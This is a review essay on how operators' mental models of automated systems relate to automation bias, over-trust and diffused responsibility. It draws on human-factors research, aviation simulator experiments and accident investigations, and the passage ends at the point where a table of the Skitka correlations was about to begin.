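# Operators' Mental Models of Automation and Their Role in Automation Bias, Over-Trust and Diffused Responsibility

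## What is an operator's mental model, and in what ways can it be wrong?

An operator's mental model is their beliefs about what an automated system does, how often it gets things wrong, and which parts of the job it leaves to the human. "Operator" covers anyone who supervises such a system or uses its advice to make decisions, including pilots, drivers, radiologists and people typing questions to an AI assistant. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long suspected that mistaken mental models cause some familiar failures, in which people follow a machine despite contrary evidence in front of them, trust it more than it merits, or leave it to handle something that is still their responsibility. Testing that suspicion requires some agreement on what a mental model is and what counts as a mistake in one.

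In Herisau, Switzerland, cars and delivery trucks looking for a residential street keep getting stuck on a steep gravel road that is closed to vehicles, and have to make risky turns to get out. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article from the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), attributes this to drivers who follow their navigation device "blindly" and ignore the signs. "Blindly" describes what the drivers did, but they may have been thinking different things. One may believe that the map is always up to date. Another may know that maps go out of date but have missed the sign while watching a cyclist. A courier may have read the sign and taken the risk because the last few shortcuts worked.

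The navigation aid advises and the driver acts, so she can decline any turn. In the other basic arrangement, the system acts and the person supervises, as when a car holds its own lane and speed while the driver watches for the moment to take over. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, a review of research on mental models, Rouse and Morris (1985) already saw human work with machines moving towards supervision, in which people watch a system that controls itself so that they can detect, diagnose and compensate for its failures. A person who receives bad advice has a chance to reject it before acting, but a supervised system may make an error without giving its supervisor that chance, and the error goes uncorrected if the supervisor does nothing.

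### What a mental model is

According to Norman (1983), in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, people build an internal model of a device by using it, and the model helps them understand and predict what the device will do. The model has to work, but it need not be technically accurate and usually isn't. After watching people use calculators, text editors, cameras and aircraft, Norman concluded that most people's models were poor and incomplete. People forget the details of a device they haven't used for a while, and they confuse similar devices. Their ability to "run" a model in their heads is very limited. They will also do extra physical work to save themselves some thought, even to the point of superstition.

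In the calculator study, Norman asked experienced users to think aloud as they solved arithmetic problems on three types of pocket calculator. One type needed two presses of the CLEAR key to empty all its registers, which store numbers during a calculation. The other types needed no clearing before a new problem. Users pressed CLEAR several times on all three. One woman wrote her partial results on paper instead of using the memory, because she was afraid of wiping something by accident. Norman thought the extra presses were sensible because they let users follow a single rule on every calculator.

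This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that poor understanding leads to too much trust, because Norman's users understood their machines badly and were more careful as a result. The effect of a gap in someone's mental model seems to depend on whether they know the gap is there. Norman allowed for this by treating a person's sense of how certain they are about each part of the model as part of the model itself.

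Rouse and Morris defined mental models more tightly, as the mechanisms by which people describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. They warned that if "mental model" just means "knowledge", research will only ever show that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks", and they conceded that their own definition did not fully escape this problem. The problem matters for any claim about causes, because if anything the operator failed to know, notice or remember can count as part of the model, an investigator can blame the model for every accident.

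One way to limit the concept of a mental model is to ask when people use one. Rasmussen (1983), in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, distinguished three levels of performance. Skill-based behaviour, such as steering round a familiar bend, runs without conscious control. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule or procedure, such as taking a set action when a particular light comes on. People move to knowledge-based behaviour only in unfamiliar situations where no rule fits. They then reason from an explicit mental model of how the system works and test plans against it. The lower levels also depend on some internal representation of the world, but people do not reason with it, and at the skill level they cannot report it.

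Rasmussen illustrated the difficulty of moving between levels with testimony from Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. One operator told Congress that he had taken a high gauge reading to mean too much coolant. He had interpreted the gauge through the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. Another described the crew trying to work out which procedure to follow, though nobody had written one for what was happening. They were still looking for a rule when they needed to reason about the plant. An operator with an adequate mental model can therefore still go wrong by not using it.

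Control theory specifies more exactly what the model must contain. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, lists four conditions for controlling any process. The controller, human or machine, must have a goal, be able to affect the process (the action condition), be able to find out what state the process is in (the observability condition), and have a model of the process. Leveson calls this the process model, and in a human controller it is the mental model. It contains how the system's variables should relate to each other, their current values, and how the process can change. A thermostat's model needs only the room temperature, the target temperature and perhaps a rule or two about heating, while a model for air traffic control needs a great many variables.

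When the process model does not match the process, Leveson expects unsafe control of four kinds:

- The controller gives a command that is unsafe.
- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
- The command is right but comes too early or too late.
- The controller stops too soon or carries on too long.

Suppose a driver wrongly believes that her car's automatic braking can detect a stationary truck. She may not brake, may brake late, or may brake and then let go because she thinks the car has taken over. If she believes that the car has stopped for good when it is only pausing, she may open the door into traffic. The scheme is good for generating such possibilities, which is Leveson's purpose, but less good as evidence. Leveson writes that incorrect process models can usually explain accidents in which parts of a system interact badly, but almost any accident will fit that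 description after the fact.

Automation gives the operator a second thing to model. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Leveson's conditions to AI and adds that a human controller also needs a model of how the AI itself behaves. In Herisau, the driver needs to know something about both the roads and the navigation aid. A resident who knows the roads will stay off the gravel road even with quite mistaken ideas about the device, while a visitor who understands the device well may still drive onto it.

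A correct mental model can also become wrong over time. In Leveson's account, designers work from an idealised system, in which valves close in the average time, and base the training on it. Real valves vary, the plant changes over the years, and procedures lag behind. Operators keep their models current through feedback and some experimenting, so they occasionally have to cross a safety boundary to find out where it is. In cars, a software update can make a driver's model outdated overnight.

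Models also differ in depth. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, adopt a distinction from earlier research on music recommenders between functional models, which cover how to use a system, and structural models, which also cover how it works inside. They primed people with one or the other before a writing task with an AI assistant. A driver with a functional model of a navigation device knows how to enter an address and follow the arrow. With a structural model, she also knows that the device computes routes from a stored map, and can infer that the map may not show a barrier put up that morning. UC Irvine's course notes, *Mental models*, give the usual teaching that functional models are good for everyday use and structural ones for breakdowns, and that people rarely pick up a structural model from use alone. That is a reasonable expectation, but the course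 notes don't test it.

### Four errors worth keeping apart

"The operator had the wrong mental model" can mean several things. The working classification below separates these errors because they call for different evidence and different remedies. Neither Norman nor Leveson divides them this way.

An operator can be wrong about how often the system fails. A driver who thinks her navigation aid misroutes her once in ten thousand trips, when the true figure is one in a hundred, sees too little reason to check it. If she overestimates the failure rate, she will waste effort on checking or switch off a useful aid.

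An operator can also be wrong about where the system fails. The error boundary separates the cases a system gets right from those it gets wrong, and for navigation aids it depends partly on gaps in the data. In *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) collected 158 detailed news reports of catastrophic incidents involving navigation technology and found that missing data on road characteristics contributed to over 24% of the incidents. News reports favor disasters, so we can infer little from this figure about ordinary wrong turns. The boundary can also move. In July 2026, some GPS routes were taking detouring drivers onto a closed road during construction near Pittsburgh, the local television station WPXI reported in *Some GPS programs guiding drivers to closed Commercial Street* (2026). A driver whose device had been right about that street for years would have had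 good reason to expect it to be right again.

A hypothetical example shows why the rate and the boundary need separate treatment. Suppose a navigation aid gives 100 routes, 90 of them good. Twenty of the routes use recently altered roads, and all ten bad routes are among them. A driver who believes the device is right 90% of the time is correct about the rate. But if she applies that figure to every route, she overrates the device on altered roads, where it is right only half the time, and underrates it everywhere else, where it is always right. If she has time to check 20 routes, the 90% figure doesn't help her choose which ones, and if she picks at random she can expect to catch 10 × 20/100 = 2 bad routes. If she knows the boundary, she can check the 20 routes that use altered roads and catch all ten.

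Operators can also be wrong about what the system is doing now. Many systems have several operating states, or modes, and behave differently in each. A driver may believe that lane-keeping is on after it has switched itself off. Researchers call this mode confusion, and the best-known cases come from aircraft cockpits. It differs from uncertainty because the operator is confident in a false belief. One of Norman's calculator users, by contrast, hesitated to clear the display in the middle of a problem because they didn't know whether the key would empty the registers too. An error like mode confusion can also happen without automation. In Leveson's example, the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring wrongly believing that the car deck doors were shut.

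Finally, an operator can be wrong about who is supposed to do what. Leveson describes the loss of a Milstar military satellite and its launch system after a typing error on a tape of data that the flight software used to steer. Each of the developers thought that someone else was testing the software with the actual tape, and nobody was. Operators can make the same mistake. For example, a driver may assume that the car monitors cross traffic when the manufacturer has left that task to her.

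In practice, these errors occur together. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, hit a truck that was crossing the highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. Dobbe quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding that the system was not designed to identify the crossing truck and could not do so. A driver unaware of this part of the error boundary could easily misunderstand the division of labour too, and assume that the car was responsible for watching for such trucks. The finding does not establish whether this driver was unaware of the limitation.

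### Behaviour, attitude and sense of duty

People attribute several kinds of failure to faulty mental models. One is automation bias, a behaviour in which an operator lets an automated cue, or the absence of one, replace a check of other available evidence or outweigh that evidence. It can lead to a commission error, in which the operator follows wrong automated advice, as when a driver follows her device onto gravel past a sign forbidding the turn. It can also lead to an omission error, in which the operator misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a driver who relies on her device to announce speed cameras passes one in plain view because the device stayed silent. If fog hides the sign, the driver who takes the bad turn has still followed wrong advice, but this is not automation bias because the sign was not available to her as evidence.

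Over-trust is the attitude of trusting a system more than its ability warrants, and a person can hold it without acting on it. Calibration is the match between trust and performance, so over-trust and distrust of a good system are both forms of poor calibration. Trust is hard to compare with performance unless both are measured on the same scale. If an operator expects 95% of the system's advice to be right and 80% is, she over-trusts it, at least on average. If she rates her trust at six out of seven, nobody can tell whether that is too much, because no level of accuracy corresponds to a six.

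Over-reliance is the behaviour that over-trust might be expected to produce. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on decisions made with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. Raees and Papangelis stress that reliance is distinct from trust, because the two do not always match. A person who has little trust in a system may still have to use it. Another may score very well by accepting everything from a highly accurate system, without distinguishing good advice from bad.

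A related term, complacency, means monitoring an automated system less than some standard requires. Unless someone has worked out how often a supervisor should look at the display, calling the supervisor complacent expresses disapproval without showing that they monitored too little.

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when a person feels less responsible for a task, and often works less hard at it, because another agent shares it. It is a change in the person's sense of duty, not in how they handle evidence or how they rate the machine. It is easy to confuse with a misunderstanding about the division of labour. The Milstar developers had a false belief about who was running the test, which is enough to explain why none of them ran it, even if they felt fully responsible for the work they thought was theirs. A radiologist who reads scans alongside an AI system, by contrast, may know that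 the diagnosis is her responsibility and still look a little less carefully because the system has also looked. Explaining the division of labour to her would not help, because she already understands it.

### How researchers find out what an operator believes

In Norman's notation, *t* is the system and M(*t*) is the user's mental model of it. An error in the model is a mismatch between M(*t*) and *t*. Nobody can observe M(*t*) directly, so researchers work from a reconstruction, C(M(*t*)), which is their own conceptual model of the user's mental model. They often compare it with somebody's description of the system, C(*t*), rather than with the system itself. A measured "error" may therefore lie in the operator's mental model, the reconstruction or the description. Leveson points out that operators' models are sometimes more accurate than designers' models, so an error in the description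 is a real possibility.

The plainest way to build the reconstruction is to ask questions that have checkable answers. Each of the four errors needs its own.

| Possible error | A question that tests for it | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| How often the system fails | Of the next 100 routes, how many will be wrong? | The system's record over many routes |
| Where it fails | Which of these ten routes will it get wrong? | What the system does with those ten |
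| What it is doing now | (Pausing a simulated drive) Which functions are on? | The simulator's log |
| Who does what | Who has to watch for crossing traffic? | The manual and the operator's instructions |

The reliability estimate in the top row is quick to collect, but it misses everything that mattered in the worked example above. Prediction tests, in the row below, come closest to measuring what Norman, and Rouse and Morris, think a mental model is for. Rouse and Morris describe several early studies in which people forecast a system's future states, and researchers used regression to infer which model would produce those forecasts. The inferred models differed systematically from the true system, so people were not merely guessing badly. Questions about how a system works are better suited to structural models, but a person can answer them correctly and still fail to apply the knowledge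 quickly. Asking operators how confident they are in each answer would also help, given how cautious Norman's users were about what they knew they did not know.

Interviews and thinking aloud give a fuller account, and Rouse and Morris value them mostly as a source of hypotheses. Much of what operators know may be pictorial and hard to put into words. Air traffic controllers in one study struggled to describe their "picture" of the traffic. In another study, operators of a simulated process said what they would do in a given situation and then did something else. They may have been describing what they thought they should do. Rouse and Morris suggest that verbal methods work best on tasks where people knowingly reason with a model, which fits Rasmussen's view that skilled performers cannot say how they perform a task.

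The remaining option is to infer the model from performance. In an experiment by Kessel and Wickens, some people learned to control a system by hand while others learned to monitor its automatic control. When both groups then monitored the system, those with manual training did clearly better, and the experimenters concluded, perhaps correctly, that the two groups had formed different mental models. Rouse and Morris call the experiment an excellent example of the method, but they warn that such results give only indirect insight, because performance depends on what people perceive and how they respond as well as on the model they use. They are more critical of a common engineering practice, in which a researcher assumes an imperfect mental model, adjusts it until a simulation performs about as badly as real people do, and then claims that people have this model. There are infinitely many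 imperfect models, and many could produce the same score.

The same objection applies with more force to a single mistake. If the only evidence for a driver's false belief is that she drove onto the gravel, that belief cannot also be used to explain why she drove there. She may have been distracted, in a hurry, or knowingly taking a risk. Blaming her mental model requires a measure of it that does not depend on the wrong turn, preferably one taken beforehand. It also requires evidence that drivers with the false belief take the gravel road more often than equally rushed and tired drivers who know better.

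## How did faulty operator understanding come to be blamed for these failures?

The first people to blame automation failures on operators' states of mind called the problem "complacency". They relied on incident reports and had no separate measure of what the operators believed. In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, and its analysts could code a report as complacency. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on complacency, quotes the definition as self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption ...".

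The definition combines a feeling, a lapse in behaviour and a false belief, on the assumption that they occur together. An analyst who read that a crew had failed to notice a slow loss of altitude could label this "complacency" and so conclude, without asking anyone, that the crew had been pleased with themselves and had taken the aircraft's state for granted.

Pilots found the idea convincing. In a survey that Earl Wiener reported in 1981, more than half of 100 airline captains called complacency a leading factor in accidents. They knew cockpits well, but they were giving an opinion about causes, and for the most part about other people's accidents. Wiener himself called the paper *Complacency: Is the Term Useful for Air Safety?*

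Studies that used finer categories gave a different picture. Gawron describes how Jones and Endsley (1996) went back to the ASRS files and coded 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992, separately for failing to monitor, having no mental model and using the wrong one. Failure to monitor was the largest problem, most often because of distraction by another task, which they counted separately from over-reliance on automation. Endsley had already coded a set of aviation accidents from 1989 to 1992 in a similar way. Of the 14 that Gawron lists, four involved a poor or wrong mental model: a take-off with ice on the aircraft, a flight into a mountain, a take-off with the rudder set wrongly, and a loss of control with a cargo door open. The misunderstanding was not obviously about automation in any of the four.

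### Bainbridge and Norman blame the job and the display

*Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) recounts that after investigators found operator errors behind the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, managers, designers and regulators called for taking people out of such systems altogether. Engineers had often modelled the operator as one more component. An early model of a naval fighter pilot assumed that "the operator remembers and executes the correct sequence of subtasks", so it did not allow for mistaken beliefs. Rasmussen's three levels of performance, described above, were one reply to this way of thinking. The other, also from 1983, came from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London.

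*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Operators are usually left with an arbitrary mixture of monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Both jobs require an understanding of the process, and Bainbridge argued that automation itself weakens that understanding.

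Bainbridge reasoned that people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Without practice, trainees mostly forget classroom theory because they have nothing to connect it to. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic controller has to act on very little information. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. When operators have to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though lack of practice has left them with less.

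Bainbridge was blunter about monitoring, concluding that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules.

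In Bainbridge's account, therefore, poor understanding is mainly a result of automation, which deprives operators of the practice they need to take over well. The vigilance problem doesn't depend on misunderstanding, because even an operator who knows exactly how often the system fails will stop noticing the display after half an hour. Bainbridge also didn't think that operators generally trusted their machines too much. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She also cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

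Most of this is argument, supported by a few studies of process control and vigilance, and Bainbridge offered it as a list of problems for research. The paper was still very influential. Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works citing it by November 2016 and traces its effect on later research into subjects including automation bias and complacency.

She observed that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault, because the controller keeps correcting for it and the readings look normal until the controller can no longer compensate. In 1990 Donald Norman, whose work on calculator users was discussed earlier, built an argument on this kind of case in *The 'Problem' with Automation*. He asked readers to imagine one captain who hands the controls to an autopilot and another who hands them to the first officer. If the aircraft starts pulling to one side, both the autopilot and the first officer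 will correct for it. The first officer will at some point mention having to keep correcting, and the captain will start to wonder why, but the autopilot gives no such signal.

The captain with the autopilot forms a false belief about the state of the aircraft, and an investigator could reasonably write that his mental model was wrong. Norman argued that the designers had given the captain no information from which to form a better one. He blamed poor feedback rather than the pilot or the amount of automation. In the classification used here, the captain's error is about what the system is doing now, and a lecture on how autopilots work would not have prevented it.

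### From complacency to automation bias

The term "complacency" was better suited to describing people who watched too little than people who followed a wrong recommendation. In 1996 Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists studying automated decision aids, named this wider problem automation bias. They defined it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. The term covered both omission and commission errors, and it shifted attention from the operator's character to how people make decisions. It also made the subject easier to test, because an experimenter can show a pilot a wrong recommendation alongside correct instruments and see which the pilot follows.

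Their definition does not mention a false belief. Someone who knows that an aid is wrong one time in ten may still use it as a shortcut when checking takes ten minutes. Researchers still had to test by experiment whether misunderstanding makes people more likely to take the shortcut.

The following year Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley supplied the vocabulary that later writers borrowed most, in *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse*. The four terms do not all describe operators:

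- **Use** is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off.
- **Misuse** is relying on it too much, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions.
- **Disuse** is neglecting it, commonly after too many false alarms.
- **Abuse** is what designers and managers do when they automate a function without proper regard for the effect on human performance.

Parasuraman and Riley added that abuse can lead to misuse and disuse. Suppose a hospital buys an alarm that sounds constantly, and nurses learn to ignore it. Buying the alarm was abuse, and it led to the nurses' disuse. Anyone who looks only at the nurses will conclude that they need training.

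Riley's own experiments had already shown why a term for over-reliance alone was not enough. As Gawron describes them, students sorted characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on a target, and could hand the sorting to an automated system that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Use of the automation was low, at 35% in normal conditions and 50% when the workload was high, and it did not drop after the automation failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation throughout a period when it was failing. A general tendency to over-trust machines would explain why those pilots kept using the automation, but not why the students made little use of a system that was often reliable.

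### Does complacency explain anything?

In the early 2000s, Sidney Dekker, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods attacked this whole vocabulary. Dekker and Hollnagel's *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) gives the fullest statement of the criticism. It defines a folk model as an everyday notion that sounds like an explanation but isn't one. It argues that such notions replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove them wrong, and that people stretch them to cover very different situations.

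The ASRS definition is open to all of these criticisms. It explains complacency in terms of self-satisfaction, which is no easier to observe. Analysts infer complacency when a crew misses a warning but do not consider it when the crew catches one, so no incident could count against the idea. The same label would fit a pilot who was tired, who was busy, or who had good reason to think that the warning was false.

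Parasuraman replied in 2008 with Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. They defended the concepts of situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust in automation. Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that researchers could measure each one through behaviour, physiology and ratings, and could distinguish it from performance. A person might, for example, perform badly with good awareness or well without it. This is a good answer for trust, which an experimenter can measure before anything goes wrong. It is a weaker answer for complacency as accident investigators had used the word, because by the time they apply it, their only evidence is usually the lapse itself.

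One questionnaire designed to measure people's potential for complacency may instead pick out those whose attention wanders in general. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed it in the early 1990s, with 20 items such as a statement about cash machines saving time compared with a bank teller. Gawron describes a later test by Prinzel and colleagues (2001), in which 40 students monitored an automated system while also managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. Students who scored high on the questionnaire did worse at monitoring, as the theory predicts, but they also did worse at tracking, which was not automated. If they had neglected the monitoring because they trusted the machine, they should have had more attention left for tracking. Questionnaire scores also correlated at 0.71 with scores on a measure of everyday absent-mindedness, such as failing to notice signposts, so the two measures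 shared about half their variance.

Two of the critics, Hollnagel and Dekker, have since widened the complaint. In *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), they argue that the field has compared people unfavourably with machines since Paul Fitts, one of its founders, wrote in 1951 of "the relative fallibility of a man to a machine". On that view, people's variability is a defect, and training is the cheap way to make them fit the equipment. Hollnagel and Dekker think this variability keeps most systems running, because people adapt to what the designers failed to foresee. They do not deny that ignorance can be dangerous, and one of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots did not know that a piece of software existed because nobody had told them.

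### Two effects that used to be causes

The folk-model dispute did not settle what produces complacency and automation bias, if they are real. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributed both to where people direct their attention. It listed three contributors to automation bias. People prefer whatever takes the least mental effort. They see the automated aid as an authority with better powers of analysis than their own. They also share the task with the aid much as they would with a colleague, so responsibility diffuses and they put in less effort.

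People now tend to claim that an operator's faulty mental model of a system causes automation bias, over-trust and diffused responsibility. In 2010, however, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias to effort-saving, deference to the machine and diffused responsibility, and did not list misunderstanding as a cause. Deference is close to over-trust, although not quite the same, since an aid really may be better than the person using it. They therefore treated diffused responsibility, and something close to over-trust, as causes of automation bias rather than as effects of misunderstanding.

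The difference matters for anyone trying to fix the problem. Suppose a radiologist learns exactly which kinds of tumour her AI system misses. If all three failures come from a faulty mental model, all three should shrink. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, she should defer less on those tumours, but she may still be short of time and leave part of the looking to the system. Now suppose the hospital makes the earlier scans appear automatically, so that checking takes her no extra effort. Parasuraman and Manzey would expect less automation bias even though her beliefs about the system have not changed, whereas the modern claim gives no reason to expect any reduction.

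The two accounts can be combined. A mistaken belief that the system rarely fails could make an operator defer to it and then follow bad advice. A mistaken belief about who checks what could produce something that closely resembles diffused responsibility. In that case, though, the mental model is one of several influences and affects behaviour indirectly, and an experiment that measures beliefs, trust and errors all at the end of a session cannot show which came first.

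### The claim arrives in AI safety

Writers on AI adopted the vocabulary of mental models more readily than the disagreements about it. Dobbe, applying Leveson's lessons to AI in 2022, urges organisations to align the mental models of designers, operators and others whom a system affects, and to keep updating them. His main example is the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, who was hit by a self-driving Uber test car while the test driver looked at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the driver's role as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of drivers and its lack of measures against "automation complacency". Dobbe takes this to show why mental models need aligning, but the finding he quotes doesn't address what the driver believed about the car. She may have known that it could miss a pedestrian. Dobbe draws on Leveson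 and Rasmussen for the theory, but he assumes the link between mental models and automation bias and cites no experiment connecting them.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) go further in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They call user misunderstanding of a system's capabilities or limits "a significant contributor to incidents of harm" and recommend qualification standards for users. Their evidence is mainly about drivers. Some studies found that people who learn driver-assistance features only by using them can misunderstand or misuse them after a few trips. Another found that drivers who had first tried a more capable system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. These findings support a link from experience to expectations and trust, at least in cars.

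Their case studies support the general claim less well. In the weeks before the Florida crash of 2016, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tried Autopilot and wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. He added that this was "not a recommended use", so he evidently knew he was breaking the rule. In their chapter on aviation, Kahn and colleagues accept that a badly designed interface can produce automation bias even in pilots who thoroughly understand the technology. Their military chapter compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's similar AEGIS. It traces the Patriot crews' excessive trust to doctrine that made automatic engagement the default, to training by rote and to the system's earlier success. The crews may well have misunderstood Patriot, but if so, they had learned that misunderstanding from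 the Army.

The definition of automation bias is also a problem. According to Kahn and colleagues, users affected by it watch less closely, trust the system too much and delegate more responsibility to it than it can handle. Because this definition includes over-trust, researchers can't use it to test whether over-trust causes the bias or merely occurs with it. The ASRS analysts had the same problem with "complacency".

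Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, are more cautious. They wrote for governments, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, and state that they make no specific policy recommendations. They list "helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs" among potential mitigations for automation bias, but their evidence is second-hand, from a literature review that Microsoft published in 2022.

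The experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe in most detail points to causes other than faulty understanding. It had 2,784 participants correct an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. Participants were less likely to fix the system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. Effort is on Parasuraman and Manzey's list, and a favourable attitude is at least close to deference. Neither measures whether participants knew how often, or where, the system went wrong. Bengio and colleagues also mention making people more accountable for their decisions, which could work even on someone who already understood the system perfectly.

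By July 2026 the old categories had become standard terms. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) treats over-reliance on AI as "a safety problem, not a UX [user experience] problem" and takes up the distinction between appropriate reliance and misuse, disuse and abuse, citing two later reviews for it, one by Parasuraman and Manzey. It also cites studies in which people often accepted wrong AI recommendations and explanations did not reliably correct their reliance. Designers usually add explanations to help users understand why the system gives the advice it does. If explanations don't reliably help, either they failed to improve users' understanding, or poor understanding was not why people accepted the advice.

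## Do people follow automation against better evidence because they misunderstand it?

The best-known experiments on automation bias gave people wrong output from an automated system when better evidence was available. Fewer experiments also measured what participants believed about the system. In those that did, participants' beliefs were often more sensible than their behaviour.

### Pilots and the false fire alarm

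In 1992, Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani gave pilots in a flight simulator an engine emergency. The automated equipment indicated severe damage to one engine, while the traditional instruments suggested that the other engine was the problem. In their philosophical paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) report that 75% of the pilots whose automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

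A quarter of the pilots went wrong without automated advice, so the emergency must have been confusing in itself. The automated checklist accounts for the other 50 percentage points, but these figures do not show what the pilots believed about the checklist.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens, in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. When it failed without an alert, the rate of omission errors reached 55%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test for commission errors in the same study, in which the engine-monitoring display falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down because of the message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine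 fire during flight preparation. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

These pilots apparently understood the limits of the message but acted as if they didn't. However, 67% of them remembered seeing at least one confirming sign that had not been there. A pilot who thinks she saw a second sign has followed her own rule. She is wrong about the state of the engine, but she may understand how far to rely on fire messages in general. A questionnaire at the end of a flight cannot show whether the false memory formed before the shutdown and contributed to it, or formed afterwards as she made sense of what she had done. The gap between knowledge and action is harder to explain for the third of pilots who recalled no such sign.

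According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots in this study were more prone to omission errors. Aviation Today raises the possibility that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt her own grasp of the situation before she suspects a fault in the computer. That would be a false belief about herself, and teaching her the failure rate of fire warnings might not change it.

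### An aid that its users underrated

The most informative experiment used students instead of pilots. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies, describes how 80 undergraduates worked with a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. If a student missed a gauge event, the gauge returned to a safe reading after ten seconds.

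Half the students had only the gauges and the map. The other half also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended what to do. Over eight trials of just over eight minutes each, the students faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, missed six, and gave a wrong recommendation for another six. Skitka had warned the students in the aided group that it might miss events or give wrong recommendations. She had also told them that their other instruments were always accurate, and at the end all of them remembered this.

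| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student in the aided group followed none of the wrong directives, and almost a quarter followed all six. These results match Aviation Today's figures for the journal version of the experiment. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it, and followed 65% of the wrong directives. Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but with 2.44 misses out of six, it should be 59%. The 65% may be the figure for wrong directives, copied into the wrong sentence.

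*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the journal version, states in its abstract that participants without automation outperformed those with it. This is true of the events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events the aided students got about five more right. A student who followed every prompt and never checked a gauge would have got 88 right, also more than the unaided average.

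On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94% of events, but they estimated about 81%. Its directives were right 94% of the time, but they estimated about 82%. They thought nearly one directive in five was wrong and knew that the gauge next to the aid was always right, so they had good reason to check the gauge. Yet they followed about two-thirds of the wrong directives, so either they did not look at the gauge or they looked without taking in what they saw. Overestimating the aid's reliability was not necessary for these errors.

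The averages leave some room for doubt. A few students may have overrated the aid even though the group underrated it. Skitka also asked for the estimates after the last trial, and the students may have thought more highly of the aid before they had used it for over an hour. But they had heard before they began that the aid would make mistakes and the gauges would not.

The experiment gives less support than expected to the obvious alternative explanation, that people follow automation to save effort. The aided students tracked the target with the joystick no better than the unaided ones and reported just as much effort. If they saved attention by not reading the gauges, they did not use it to improve their tracking.

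### The students who thought better of the aid

An average can hide a link between individual students' beliefs and their errors, so Skitka correlated the aided students' answers to the final questionnaire with their errors. In the table below, a correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly, and −1 that one fell perfectly as the other rose.

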